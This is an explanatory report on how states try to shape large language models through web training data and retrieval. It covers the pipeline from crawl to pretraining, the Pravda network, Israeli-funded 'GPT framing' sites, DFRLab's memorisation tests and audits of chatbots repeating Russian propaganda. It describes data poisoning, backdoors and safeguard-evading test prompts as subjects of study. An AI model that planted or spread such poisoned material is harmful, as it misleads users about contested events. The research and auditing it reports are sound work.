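# State influence operations through AI training data, and rules on data provenance

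## How web text becomes training data, and where a state can act on it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text, most of which comes from the open web. Governments publish a lot of it, and some also decide what everyone else in the country may publish. A state can therefore affect what a model learns without dealing with the company that trains it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, describe the result as a kind of laundering, in which the model's answer repeats the government's version of events without naming the government as the source.

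An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents, open or covert, to shape what a target audience believes. These operations have usually targeted readers and viewers directly. But many people now ask chatbots about the news, so the content of a web page that hardly anyone visits may still reach them through a model. Some developers have begun to filter propaganda out of their training data, and the European Union and California require companies to disclose some information about where their training data came from.

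How much a state can achieve this way depends on routine engineering, which is easiest to see by following one article. Suppose a state news agency publishes on Monday a story in English about a border dispute.

### From the web page to the corpus

First, a crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, has to find the story. The large AI companies run their own crawlers, but the best documented one belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive supplies many training sets. Its November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages, which is only a sample of the web. Common Crawl steers its crawler with two rankings based on links: one measures how few links separate a site from the rest of the web, and the other measures how many well-linked sites point to it. According to a reply in the online discussion thread *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*,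 the first ranking also limits how many addresses from each site the crawler keeps on its list. So a new site that nobody links to will get few pages into the archive, however many it publishes, but an established news agency doesn't have this problem.

The publisher may also turn the crawler away. Common Crawl encourages publishers to use robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the crawlers it does not want, and also accepts legal requests. A state agency that wants the widest possible audience has little reason to use either. The story's absence from one month's archive proves little, though, because the crawler returns less and less often to pages that do not change (Common Crawl, 2026).

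The crawler saves the page's code, including its menus, advertisements and cookie notices, and an extraction program then tries to keep only the text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that Common Crawl stores the page as the server first sends it, before a browser has run any scripts. If the agency's site uses scripts to load the body of its articles, the saved page doesn't contain the story, so it is lost at this stage. If the server sends the text with the page, the story should survive extraction mostly intact.

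The next step is filtering, which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in unusual detail in *Olmo 3*, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. A blocklist of web addresses removed spam and adult sites, simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language classifier removed everything not in English. These filters discarded about 85 percent of the documents, far more than any later step, and left 38.8 billion. The border story passes these filters, but the agency's Russian or Chinese version does not. Other developers may still pick that version up. For example, the multilingual corpus that *FineWeb2* (2025) describes begins with exactly the documents that an English filter rejects, about 60 percent of the extracted text.

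Next the developers remove duplicates. For Olmo 3, exact copies made up two thirds of what remained. A further pass caught near-copies, such as one text on several sites with different headers and footers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. If a state tries to fill a corpus by posting the same text a thousand times, only one copy will remain, but if it rewords the text each time, many versions may survive. Removing duplicates can also make state media harder to keep out, because the surviving copy may be on a blog that reprinted the story, which a blocklist of state-owned sites will miss. Some corpora are less strict about duplicates. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) notes that FineWeb, another widely used corpus, removes them only within each crawl, so a story that turns up in five crawls can count five times.

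The 9.7 billion documents left for Olmo 3 then received a topic label and a quality score. The quality classifier had learned from explanatory answers and chatbot conversations as good examples and a sample of ordinary web text as bad ones. It does not measure whether a page is true or who is behind it, so a well-edited piece of propaganda could easily outscore an honest but clumsy eyewitness report. Ettinger and colleagues used the scores to discard low-scoring pages and to repeat the best ones up to seven times. They also raised the share of science, mathematics and software, which reduced the share left for politics.

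The final training text drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. The border story's chances are better than that, because the early filters did most of the discarding and an ordinary English news article should pass them. Roughly a third of the documents left after deduplication got in.

### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the corpus. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more probable next time. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The border story supplies perhaps a thousand of them, and on its own it will usually have no detectable effect on the model. A detectable effect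 is more likely if many other documents make the same claims in similar words, or if hardly any other documents cover the dispute.

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Some developers then add an intermediate stage with better data. For Olmo 3, this stage included more high-scoring web pages, so a story with a good score could appear in training again. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then usually on pairs of better and worse answers and on exercises with rewards for correct results.

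Post-training can weaken whatever the story contributed. Graf and colleagues planted biased text in the pretraining data of small models and found that ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers, removed much of the bias. But post-training can also introduce a slant, as can later changes to a chatbot's software. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged that a change to its Grok chatbot had steered it towards a particular political topic. Anyone who finds a slanted answer therefore has to consider whether the developer introduced the slant.

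### Learning from an article and looking it up

The story can also reach a user much more directly, because many chatbots search the web while they answer a question, a process known as retrieval. The system fetches some pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model's weights do not change, and the story need not have been in any training set, so it can appear in an answer on the Monday afternoon. By contrast, the web text behind Olmo 3 ends on 31 December 2024, and the paper came out about a year later.

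The state's text still has to appear in the search results. This is easier in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published so little that unreliable ones dominate the results. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, warns that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Pages that a model retrieves can strongly affect its answers. Li and colleagues found that retrieving a country's state media moved answers about territorial disputes towards that country's claims.

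Retrieval and training also differ in how easily a developer can undo the damage. If a site turns out to carry fabricated news, the developer can add it to a blocklist, and the next search will skip it. The blocklist won't stop sites the developer hasn't identified, and the same articles may reappear at a new address.

Once a model is trained, a state has nothing comparable to block. Whatever the model learned from the story is spread over numbers that billions of other documents also helped to set, so there is no entry to delete. Waight and colleagues cite evidence that it is hard to remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model. The developer can add corrective examples in post-training or filter the model's output, but the sure remedy is to take the text out of the corpus and train again, which no company will do over one bad website. Pretraining the larger Olmo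 3 model, which is small by commercial standards, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors.

### Three ways a state can act

A state can set up websites and fill them with articles in bulk for crawlers or search tools to collect, whether or not any person reads them. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, named this "LLM grooming". The usual example is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin news. When the target is a training set, this is a form of data poisoning, which means placing text in training data to change how the trained model behaves. The change may be a general slant or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen.

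Flooding of this sort is, by definition, intended to influence models, but that intention is hard to prove. A site that publishes hundreds of articles a day might be seeking search rankings or human readers instead, and its pages would look much the same. The pipeline also makes flooding less effective, because new sites have few links and copied articles are reduced to one.

A state can also shape training data without having AI in mind, by controlling its own media and censoring the rest. Waight and colleagues stress that these work together, since state coordination adds text to the web and censorship removes text that would have contradicted it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model trained with Russian propaganda filtered out, gives the example of Russia's restrictions on "LGBT propaganda". Because the law in effect criminalises the opposing view, Russian-language text on the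 subject is one-sided even where no state outlet wrote it.

Waight and colleagues say this mechanism for skewing a corpus is similar to data poisoning but "does not necessarily require intent". Democracies can contribute too, because state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, include the editorially independent BBC as well as Russia's RT. Li and colleagues observe that such outlets typically offer their articles free and in large numbers. These outlets also tend to be the established sites that the link rankings favour. If states learn to exploit this deliberately, they will already have a large stock of published text.

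Finally, a state can choose the corpus directly. It can pass rules on which sources developers may use, as China has done, or pay for a model or dataset and attach conditions to the money. The text then does not have to get past a crawler's rankings or a quality filter, because the people who run the filters are following the state's instructions. A state that does this intends to shape models, though not necessarily to deceive anyone, and its purpose may be defensive, such as keeping out another government's propaganda.

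Intent matters for assigning blame and for deciding whether sanctions or exposure might work. A government that censors its newspapers for domestic reasons is unlikely to stop because the censorship has also skewed a chatbot. Intent matters much less to a developer deciding what to filter, since text has the same effect on a model's weights whatever its publisher intended.

### What has to be shown

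A claim that a state has influenced a model raises three separate questions: whether the text is on the web, whether it is in a training set, and whether it changes the model's answers. People often assume that text on the web has changed a model's answers. This is a mistake, because most web text never enters a given training set, and most of the text that does has no visible effect.

Anyone with a browser or a web archive can check whether a text is online. Researchers can check whether it is in a training set by searching the corpus, if the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute has. Most companies have not, so researchers rely mainly on memorisation tests, in which they give the model the start of a known text and see whether it completes the passage word for word. If it does, that is good evidence that the passage was in the training data, though perhaps in a copy or a quotation.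 A failed test is only weak evidence that the text was absent, because models do not memorise most of what they train on.

The hardest question is whether the text changes a model's answers. The clean experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the text, but that costs too much at commercial scale. Researchers instead use small models, or question commercial chatbots and look for patterns. If a chatbot that can search the web repeats a false story, it may have found the story a second earlier, so the answer doesn't show that training was the cause. Researchers have evidence on all three questions for Chinese state-scripted news.

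Better records would make the question about training sets much easier to answer. Data provenance is the record of where data came from, who made and changed it, and under what terms. When a document enters a corpus, often the only part of this record left is a web address, and if the document is a reprint, the address identifies the site that reprinted it rather than the original publisher. People compare training data to a software supply chain because a company that trains on other people's text inherits any sabotage in it, much as a company that builds a program from other people's components does. Software firms record where each component came from and use hashes and signatures to detect tampering, which suggests that AI developers could do the same with their data.

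## The Pravda network: articles published in bulk for crawlers

VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, brought the Pravda network to public notice in February 2024 with its report *Portal Kombat* (2024). Its analysts had started with one suspicious news site aimed at France and followed shared servers, icons and page code to 193 sites, which they named Portal Kombat. Of these, 147 were older sites, the earliest from 2013, that carried mostly harmless local news for towns in Russia and Ukraine. Another 41 appeared between April and December 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and addressed Russian speakers there. The remaining five began publishing in June 2023 in French, German, Polish, Spanish and English. They had "pravda", the Russian word for truth, in their addresses and grew into what researchers now call the Pravda network.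 The network has no connection with the newspaper of that name.

The sites publish only copied material. Software takes posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, reports from Russian news agencies such as TASS and RIA Novosti, and notices from official websites, then translates and publishes them day and night. Nobody seems to check the results. In a TASS report about Catherine Colonna, then the French foreign minister, the software translated her surname as "the Column". The five sites published 152,464 articles this way in less than three months.

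The operators kept expanding the network after VIGINUM's report. By early 2025 they were using 140 subdomains (separate addresses under one main domain) and targeting more than 83 countries and regions, according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025). Some editions were in Welsh and Basque, and others were devoted to NATO, Donald Trump and Emmanuel Macron. DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It did this work with CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates influence operations.

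VIGINUM and DFRLab trace the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, and its founder Yevgeny Shevchenko. Archived copies of two early sites carry TigerWeb's logo. The company's own website shared a Google advertising code with several news portals, and the older and newer sites load their content through an identical internal interface. This is good evidence about who built the sites, but much weaker evidence about who orders or pays for the work. Shevchenko's online CV lists a job at a state-owned IT company in Crimea in 2015 and 2016, and DFRLab found that TigerWeb has clients close to the occupation authorities. No contract or instruction from Moscow is publicly known. The EU nevertheless sanctioned TigerWeb and Shevchenko in July 2025.

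### Output and readership

The figure most often quoted for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, comes from a yearly rate estimated in the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The researchers picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted what each published in 48 hours in January or February 2025, and scaled the average up to the whole network and a full year. One Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles in the sample, while the much busier American site was not included. With a different ten sites, the estimate could easily have been twice as high or half as high. Later accounts, including one by Daly for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media, presented the yearly rate as a total for 2024.

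CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts 15,046,455 articles from June 2023 to 28 October 2026, on 88 sites and in 47 languages. Of these, 6.8 million date from 2025 and 5.2 million from 2026, which leaves about 3 million from June 2023 to the end of 2024. The total for 2024 was therefore probably well under 3.6 million. Pulse-Z reports an Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimate of about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, which would make the year's total about 2.2 million.

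Output roughly tripled in 2025 but has since levelled off, and the EU sanctions had no visible effect on it. It averaged nearly 19,000 articles a day in 2025, and CheckFirst measured about 18,000 a day in October 2026.

Very few people read the network's articles. VIGINUM estimated that the five original sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November 2023, or around three visits per article if they had kept up their summer publishing rate. The American Sunlight Project found that the American site received 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and that the typical Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. The American site's traffic is a slightly unfair measure because DFRLab's records show that the site had opened only in November, but the older sites' traffic was also very low for such a large output.

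### Whether chatbots are the intended audience

This mismatch led the American Sunlight Project to suggest that the operators were publishing for machines. Its researchers noted that the sites had no search function, that pictures and videos overlapped, and that scrolling often failed. They argued that Russian propagandists are willing to spend money when they want human readers, as RT's easy-to-use website shows. They also noted that the network started within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and that its operators had optimised the sites for search engines, whose crawlers work much like those of AI companies. They wrote that the network "may have been custom-built to flood large language models", and listed two other compatible motives. The operators might want to saturate the web so that people come across pro-Russian claims somewhere, or to make the claims more believable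 by repeating them in several places.

The timing is the weakest part of this argument. Shevchenko's aggregators are about a decade older than ChatGPT, and their expansion follows the war more closely than the spread of chatbots. The first wave of new sites for Ukraine dates from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The sites' bad design is mainly a sign that nobody spent much on them, as one would expect of a cheap automated operation whatever its purpose. Posting the same article on dozens of subdomains is also a poor way to get it into a training set if the developer deletes duplicates, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. The American Sunlight Project acknowledged that it did not know whether developers generally do this, and the network's operators may not have known either.

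Search ranking explains much of what the network does. When VIGINUM searched Google for general terms such as "France Ukraine", the French Pravda site did not appear among the first results. It could rank first for narrow queries about current events, as it did in October 2023 for "leader palestine syndicate". Covering every minor event in every language is a sensible way to appear in such searches. Several of the older portals also carried Google's advertising code, so they may have started as a business that earned money from visitors. Sanctions are another motive. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes the sites as a workaround for Russian outlets that sanctions have cut off from foreign audiences.

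A site built for search engines now also reaches chatbots. A chatbot that looks up an obscure event, which is often a data void, may find the same page that Google ranks first. Most of the evidence therefore fits both explanations. For example, the network's robots.txt file directs crawlers to a sitemap, a list of page addresses that saves them from having to find each page through links. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, gives this as one reason why Common Crawl has collected so many Pravda pages. But ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps for Google. The file is evidence that the operators welcome crawlers, but it is little evidence of which crawlers they have in mind.

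There is better evidence that Russian propagandists were discussing the idea of influencing AI models. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, spoke to a conference of Russian officials. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, he told them that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". That was a month before the American Sunlight Project coined its term, so the officials did not get the idea from Western researchers' warnings about the network. However, Dougan has no known role in running the Pravda sites, and he had reason to exaggerate if he hoped for official support.

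In *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) reported for Bloomberg on 73 leaked files from another Russian operator, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. In a plan for Germany dated 15 January, the firm's staff recorded the creation of 200,000 web pages and set monthly targets that included editing 100 articles and using edited articles to "train" six AI platforms. Most of the files do not carry the firm's logo, but European officials and researchers believed they were genuine. Baker and Bengani also used historical internet records to confirm that the 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all of them at one Russian address that also appears in the files.

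The same files lend some support to the theory that operations like these exist partly to impress the people who fund them. The Social Design Agency worked with performance targets and case studies, much as a consulting firm does. An outsider cannot retrain six commercial models a month by editing articles, so that target looks more like something to report to a client than a description of a technique. A contractor reporting to a client has a strong reason to produce large numbers, which could help explain the 15 million articles. Whether TigerWeb is such a contractor is a guess, because nobody has published evidence of how it is paid.

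At least one Russian firm has planned to influence AI models, and the Pravda network's operators quite plausibly now hope to do the same. The evidence does not show that they built the network for this purpose, but descriptions of their aim have become more confident. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote for NewsGuard that the network was "deliberately infiltrating" the data that chatbots retrieve, and reported that leading chatbots repeated its false claims 33 percent of the time. By April 2026 DFRLab considered the network "almost certainly intended" to shape models' responses, although the only new evidence of intent in its audit was the sitemap and robots.txt.

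### An Israeli contract to influence ChatGPT

In Israel's case there is a contract. American law requires anyone who does political work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file the terms. Sludge (2025) reported that Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered on 18 September 2025 for work worth $6 million until the end of that year. The media company Havas hired the firm on behalf of the State of Israel. Clock Tower agreed to provide "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the filing as quoted by the online magazine Responsible Statecraft. The aim is to influence how models such as ChatGPT present a topic.

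The firm then built the websites. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, published in the first weeks of the 2026 US-Israeli war with Iran, identified 11 of them, including Paxpoint, Justorium and Fact Signal. The sites had published hundreds of pages of articles since the war began. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that they were intended to influence search engines and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He denied that this amounted to a foreign influence campaign and described the work as correcting false claims by Iran. In an informal test that covered only retrieval, the newspaper's reporters could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite the sites.

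A second Israeli-funded project followed in the summer of 2026. Gault (2026) reported in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, for 404 Media, that the "Hanover Institute for Public Policy" published more than 100 articles in less than a month. Each headline is a question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The site includes an llms.txt file, which is meant to make a website easier for language models to read. A detection tool classified the three articles that 404 Media tested as entirely AI-written. Piro, the advertising firm behind the institute, sells "AI Story Optimization" to companies that want chatbots to describe their brands favorably.

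The evidence of intent is much stronger here than for the Pravda network, because the contractor signed an undertaking and confirmed it in public, but the evidence of effect is no stronger. The volume is also far smaller, at most a few thousand pages compared with millions. The Israeli sites carry a notice of who pays for them, whereas the Pravda sites conceal their operators. The notice may not help chatbot users much, though. On the Hanover site it appears at the bottom of each page, and the programs that extract text from web pages for training try to discard footers. A model could therefore learn from an article without the disclosure being in its training data.

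### What DFRLab found in Common Crawl

DFRLab's April 2026 audit is the most direct attempt so far to trace such propaganda from the web to a model. Its researchers first searched Common Crawl for pages from several known operations, then ran memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta. They used a base model because post-training tends to hide what a chatbot has memorised.

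The researchers found 37 English-language articles from the Pravda network in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks Common Crawl had probably begun to rank the domain more highly. A likely reason is that in autumn 2024 the operators moved their sites under a single domain, news-pravda.com, and redirected the old addresses to it. Links that had pointed to dozens of small sites then led to one large one, which would raise its ranking. The move may also make the growth look larger than it was, because the English edition previously had its own domain, pravda-en.com. If the researchers counted only the new domain, they missed any earlier pages that Common Crawl had saved from the old one.

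Even if a single monthly crawl of about 2 billion pages contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up only 0.002 percent of it. The real share of any one crawl is probably smaller, because the 40,000 appear to be the total for the whole archive. Common Crawl has also missed most of what the network publishes. CheckFirst counts 2.4 million articles on the English site up to October 2026. Perhaps 1.5 million of those existed when DFRLab made its count, and the crawler had saved only two or three percent of them. Filtering would reduce the number further, since many of the pages are machine-translated copies of Telegram posts, and rules about length and quality should remove a fair number of these.

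DFRLab nonetheless predicts that the pages will "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on matters that concern Russian foreign policy. Their small share of the whole crawl does not rule this out, because the effect depends on their share of the pages on a given subject. One page in 50,000 will not change what a model learns about the invasion of Ukraine, on which there are millions of other pages. It might change what the model learns about a minor politician in Moldova, particularly in a language with little training text. But DFRLab did not measure shares by subject, and it counted only English pages, so its count does not establish the effect it predicts. It also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents planted a backdoor, which is different from shifting a model's general account of events.

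The memorisation tests gave their clearest result for an article that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published openly in January 2023. The article repeated the false Kremlin story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and Llama completed it almost word for word, so it was very probably in Meta's training data in some form. DFRLab attributes the memorisation to the repeated archiving. That may be right, but reprints on other sites could have contributed as much. Meta removes duplicates, and 17 captures of one address are the easiest to find, while reprints with different text around them would be more likely to survive.

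The covert operations did worse. Doppelgänger, a long-running Russian campaign that US authorities attribute to the Social Design Agency, is best known for imitating the websites of Western newspapers. Common Crawl saved nearly 10,000 pages from Doppelgänger's news site RRN during 2023, yet DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. The researchers concluded that Doppelgänger "has made little progress" in compromising models. A failed memorisation test cannot establish this, because Llama could have trained on thousands of different RRN articles, once each, without being able to recite one. The result does show that a site can have many pages archived without leaving a visible trace in a model.

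Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish Chinese state media on sites posing as independent news outlets. It failed because the sites load the text of each article with JavaScript scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. DFRLab's researchers opened several of the archived pages and found no article text. Llama also showed no sign of having been trained on the articles. The operators had presumably chosen a modern web template to make their sites look professional to human visitors.

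Glassbridge sites also host paid press releases, however, and these load without JavaScript. Llama reproduced one almost word for word, an announcement by CGTN, China's international state broadcaster, of a documentary about the Iraq War, timed to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy in March 2023. The model could also supply the phone numbers and web addresses of firms linked to Glassbridge. DFRLab treats this as further evidence that Glassbridge material reached the model, but its illustration of the CGTN release shows a credit to PR Newswire, a commercial service that distributes press releases to many websites. Llama could have learned the text from any of those sites.

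Both political texts that Llama memorised thus came from state broadcasters that published under their own names. Two texts are a small sample, but they fit the advantage that established outlets have with crawlers. Covert networks lack this advantage and sometimes, as with Glassbridge, hinder their own efforts.

None of these tests provides evidence on whether Pravda articles have entered a model. Llama 3.1 405B has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, when the five original sites had been running for six months. Even Olmo 3's web text runs only to the end of 2024, when Common Crawl was just starting to collect Pravda pages in quantity. At least 12 million of the network's 15 million articles are from 2025 or later. A proper test needs the base version of a large model trained on text from 2025 or 2026, which companies rarely release. DFRLab says it could not evaluate how much of the material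 models have memorised, although it declares in the same audit that training data "has already been compromised". That is accurate for RT's article, but for the Pravda network the audit establishes only that the text is in an archive developers draw from.

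## Audits of whether chatbots repeat Russian propaganda

Since early 2025, newsrooms, think tanks and universities have been testing how often chatbots give wrong answers when asked about Russian propaganda claims. Their figures vary widely. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that monitors disinformation, reports a rate of about 70 percent for two models. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), a much larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reports less than 10 percent for five models.

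Two tests less than seven weeks apart in the spring of 2025 found failure rates of 33 percent and 5 percent. The auditors asked different questions and counted different things as failures, and improvements in the models cannot explain a difference this large.

### Two tests in the spring of 2025

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 percent of the time. They tested each chatbot on 15 claims that the network had spread, using three prompts per claim. The "innocent" prompt asked about the claim neutrally, and the "leading" prompt assumed it was true and asked for more detail. The "malign" prompt was meant to make the chatbot write misinformation, and sometimes included instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, NewsGuard's analysts classed 151 as misinformation, 217 as debunks and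 82 as non-responses, in which the chatbot did not commit itself. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles that made the false claims.

Sadeghi and Blachez gave no separate rate for each kind of prompt. Separate rates would have been useful, because a chatbot that writes propaganda on request has not misled the person who requested it. But malign prompts can't explain the whole result. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of the question "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Donald Trump's social network had never been available in Ukraine. Four gave a false answer when asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

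For *LLMs grooming or data voids*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. Five of their 13 prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five asked about very specific details from Pravda stories. They entered every prompt into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, to allow for random variation and location, which produced 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5 percent) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the link to support a false claim.

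Part of the difference comes from scoring. NewsGuard classed an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. They also tested fewer chatbots and included three fairly easy prompts. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, replications also differ because chatbots do better once debunks are online, and NewsGuard tests claims in the month when they are spreading. By April, NewsGuard's own report was one of the debunks chatbots could find. But the network had spread the 15 claims at various times since April 2022, so they were not all new in March.

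### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues also examined whether LLM grooming or data voids better explained why chatbots cite Pravda sites. They reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear in answers to many kinds of questions. But all 34 links came from prompts about narrow or obscure claims, and none from the three prompts about well-known claims, so they concluded that data voids were the better explanation.

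Other evidence supports the claim that chatbots go wrong mainly where good sources are scarce. Sadeghi (2025) reports in *AI and Data Voids* that when NewsGuard asked chatbots about the Bucha massacre, which the world's press covered heavily, all of them except the Chinese model DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich similarly found in a working paper that chatbots gave more inaccurate answers on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

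However, the pattern is a poor test of grooming, because a successful campaign would also show up mainly in answers to obscure questions, where its articles have few competitors. Sadeghi accepts that data voids matter but argues that propagandists exploit them on purpose. Her best example is a Russian state media report that a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025 killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military told NewsGuard that it had no such instructor. Before the story appeared, the name had referred online to an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American, so chatbots that searched for the instructor found mostly Russian reports, and several repeated them as fact.

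Reputable outlets don't cover events that never happened, so anyone who invents an event also creates a data void, which lasts until somebody publishes a debunk. For claims of this kind, "data void" describes the conditions under which a planted story succeeds, so it is compatible with the explanation that someone planted the story.

Alyukov and colleagues reply that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas the Pravda sites copy pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a reasonable point about the operators' intent, but a network that republishes everything will still fill many voids, and chatbot users will get the same answers whether or not the operators targeted those voids.

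The remaining dispute is mostly about how alarmed to be. Alyukov and colleagues warn that Russian operators exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and that Western reports can help them exaggerate it. They would rather search engines warned users about data voids and worked with news organisations to fill them. Sadeghi recommends giving developers a constantly updated supply of debunks and suspect web addresses. NewsGuard sells such a supply in a product called FAILSafe, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

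Data from NewsGuard and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) suggest that the Pravda network matters less than the attention it receives would imply. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. That autumn, a study by Maristany de las Casas for ISD found only two Pravda links in 300 chatbot answers.

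### Citing, repeating and endorsing

A chatbot can link to a Russian site while rejecting its claims, or repeat the claims without linking to the site. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5 percent of its answers. Copilot confirmed them only 3.8 percent of the time in Switzerland, but a count of links alone would have ranked it worst because it produced nearly all the links to Pravda.

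ISD counted citations in chatbot answers. Maristany de las Casas asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek questions in five languages about five aspects of the war, such as peace talks and military recruitment. Eighteen percent of the answers cited a Russian state-attributed source, a category that runs from government websites and RT to covert sites with links to Russian intelligence. Some of these citations are legitimate, since a good answer to the question about the main obstacles to peace might well link to a statement of Russia's position. Others are worse than they look because the source is hard to recognize. ChatGPT, for example, cited an Azerbaijani site's repost of an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that it came from RT.

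The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, also counted only citations, arguing that there is no universal standard for measuring bias. Its broad definition of "state-aligned" media includes any outlet that repeats a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence (FDD, 2026). By that measure, 57 percent of answers to questions about global conflicts contained state-aligned propaganda, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The figure is high partly because an otherwise accurate answer was counted if it had a single link to such an outlet.

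Counting links can also miss sources. GDI found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, one of which left no citations, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to work out where the material came from.

Reporters Without Borders tested whether chatbots would provide material from RT and Sputnik, which the EU has sanctioned, when a user asked for it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did so, Gemini and Mistral's Vibe did so after repeated requests, and only Meta AI refused. The chatbots did not consistently mention the sanctions. These results are evidence about whether companies comply with the sanctions, but they don't show that users were deceived, since a person who asks for RT's headlines knows where they come from.

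The British think tank Demos came closer to measuring endorsement. In July 2026, its study *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine, 2026) tested how models handled the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a supposed human rights group that the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin set up and that the EU and the United States have sanctioned. According to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, wrote prompts in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, and collected about 3,000 answers. When asked whether Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini cited one of the foundation's articles as evidence that it was.

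In 16.6 percent of the answers, the model either endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims. If the researchers had counted missing context as failure, their headline figure would have been 47.5 percent. The choice of models probably raised the rate somewhat, because GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2 are small and cheap. OpenAI objected that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini and had offered it only to developers, not to ChatGPT users.

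Definitions affect the results most in GDI's study. GDI collected 128 answers on contested or false claims from each of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and found that about 70 percent repeated the claim. But it counted an answer as a repeat even if the answer named the source and cast doubt on it. When asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence, noted that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media, and said it could find no independent confirmation. A chatbot probably couldn't do much better on a front-line village that no other outlet has written about.

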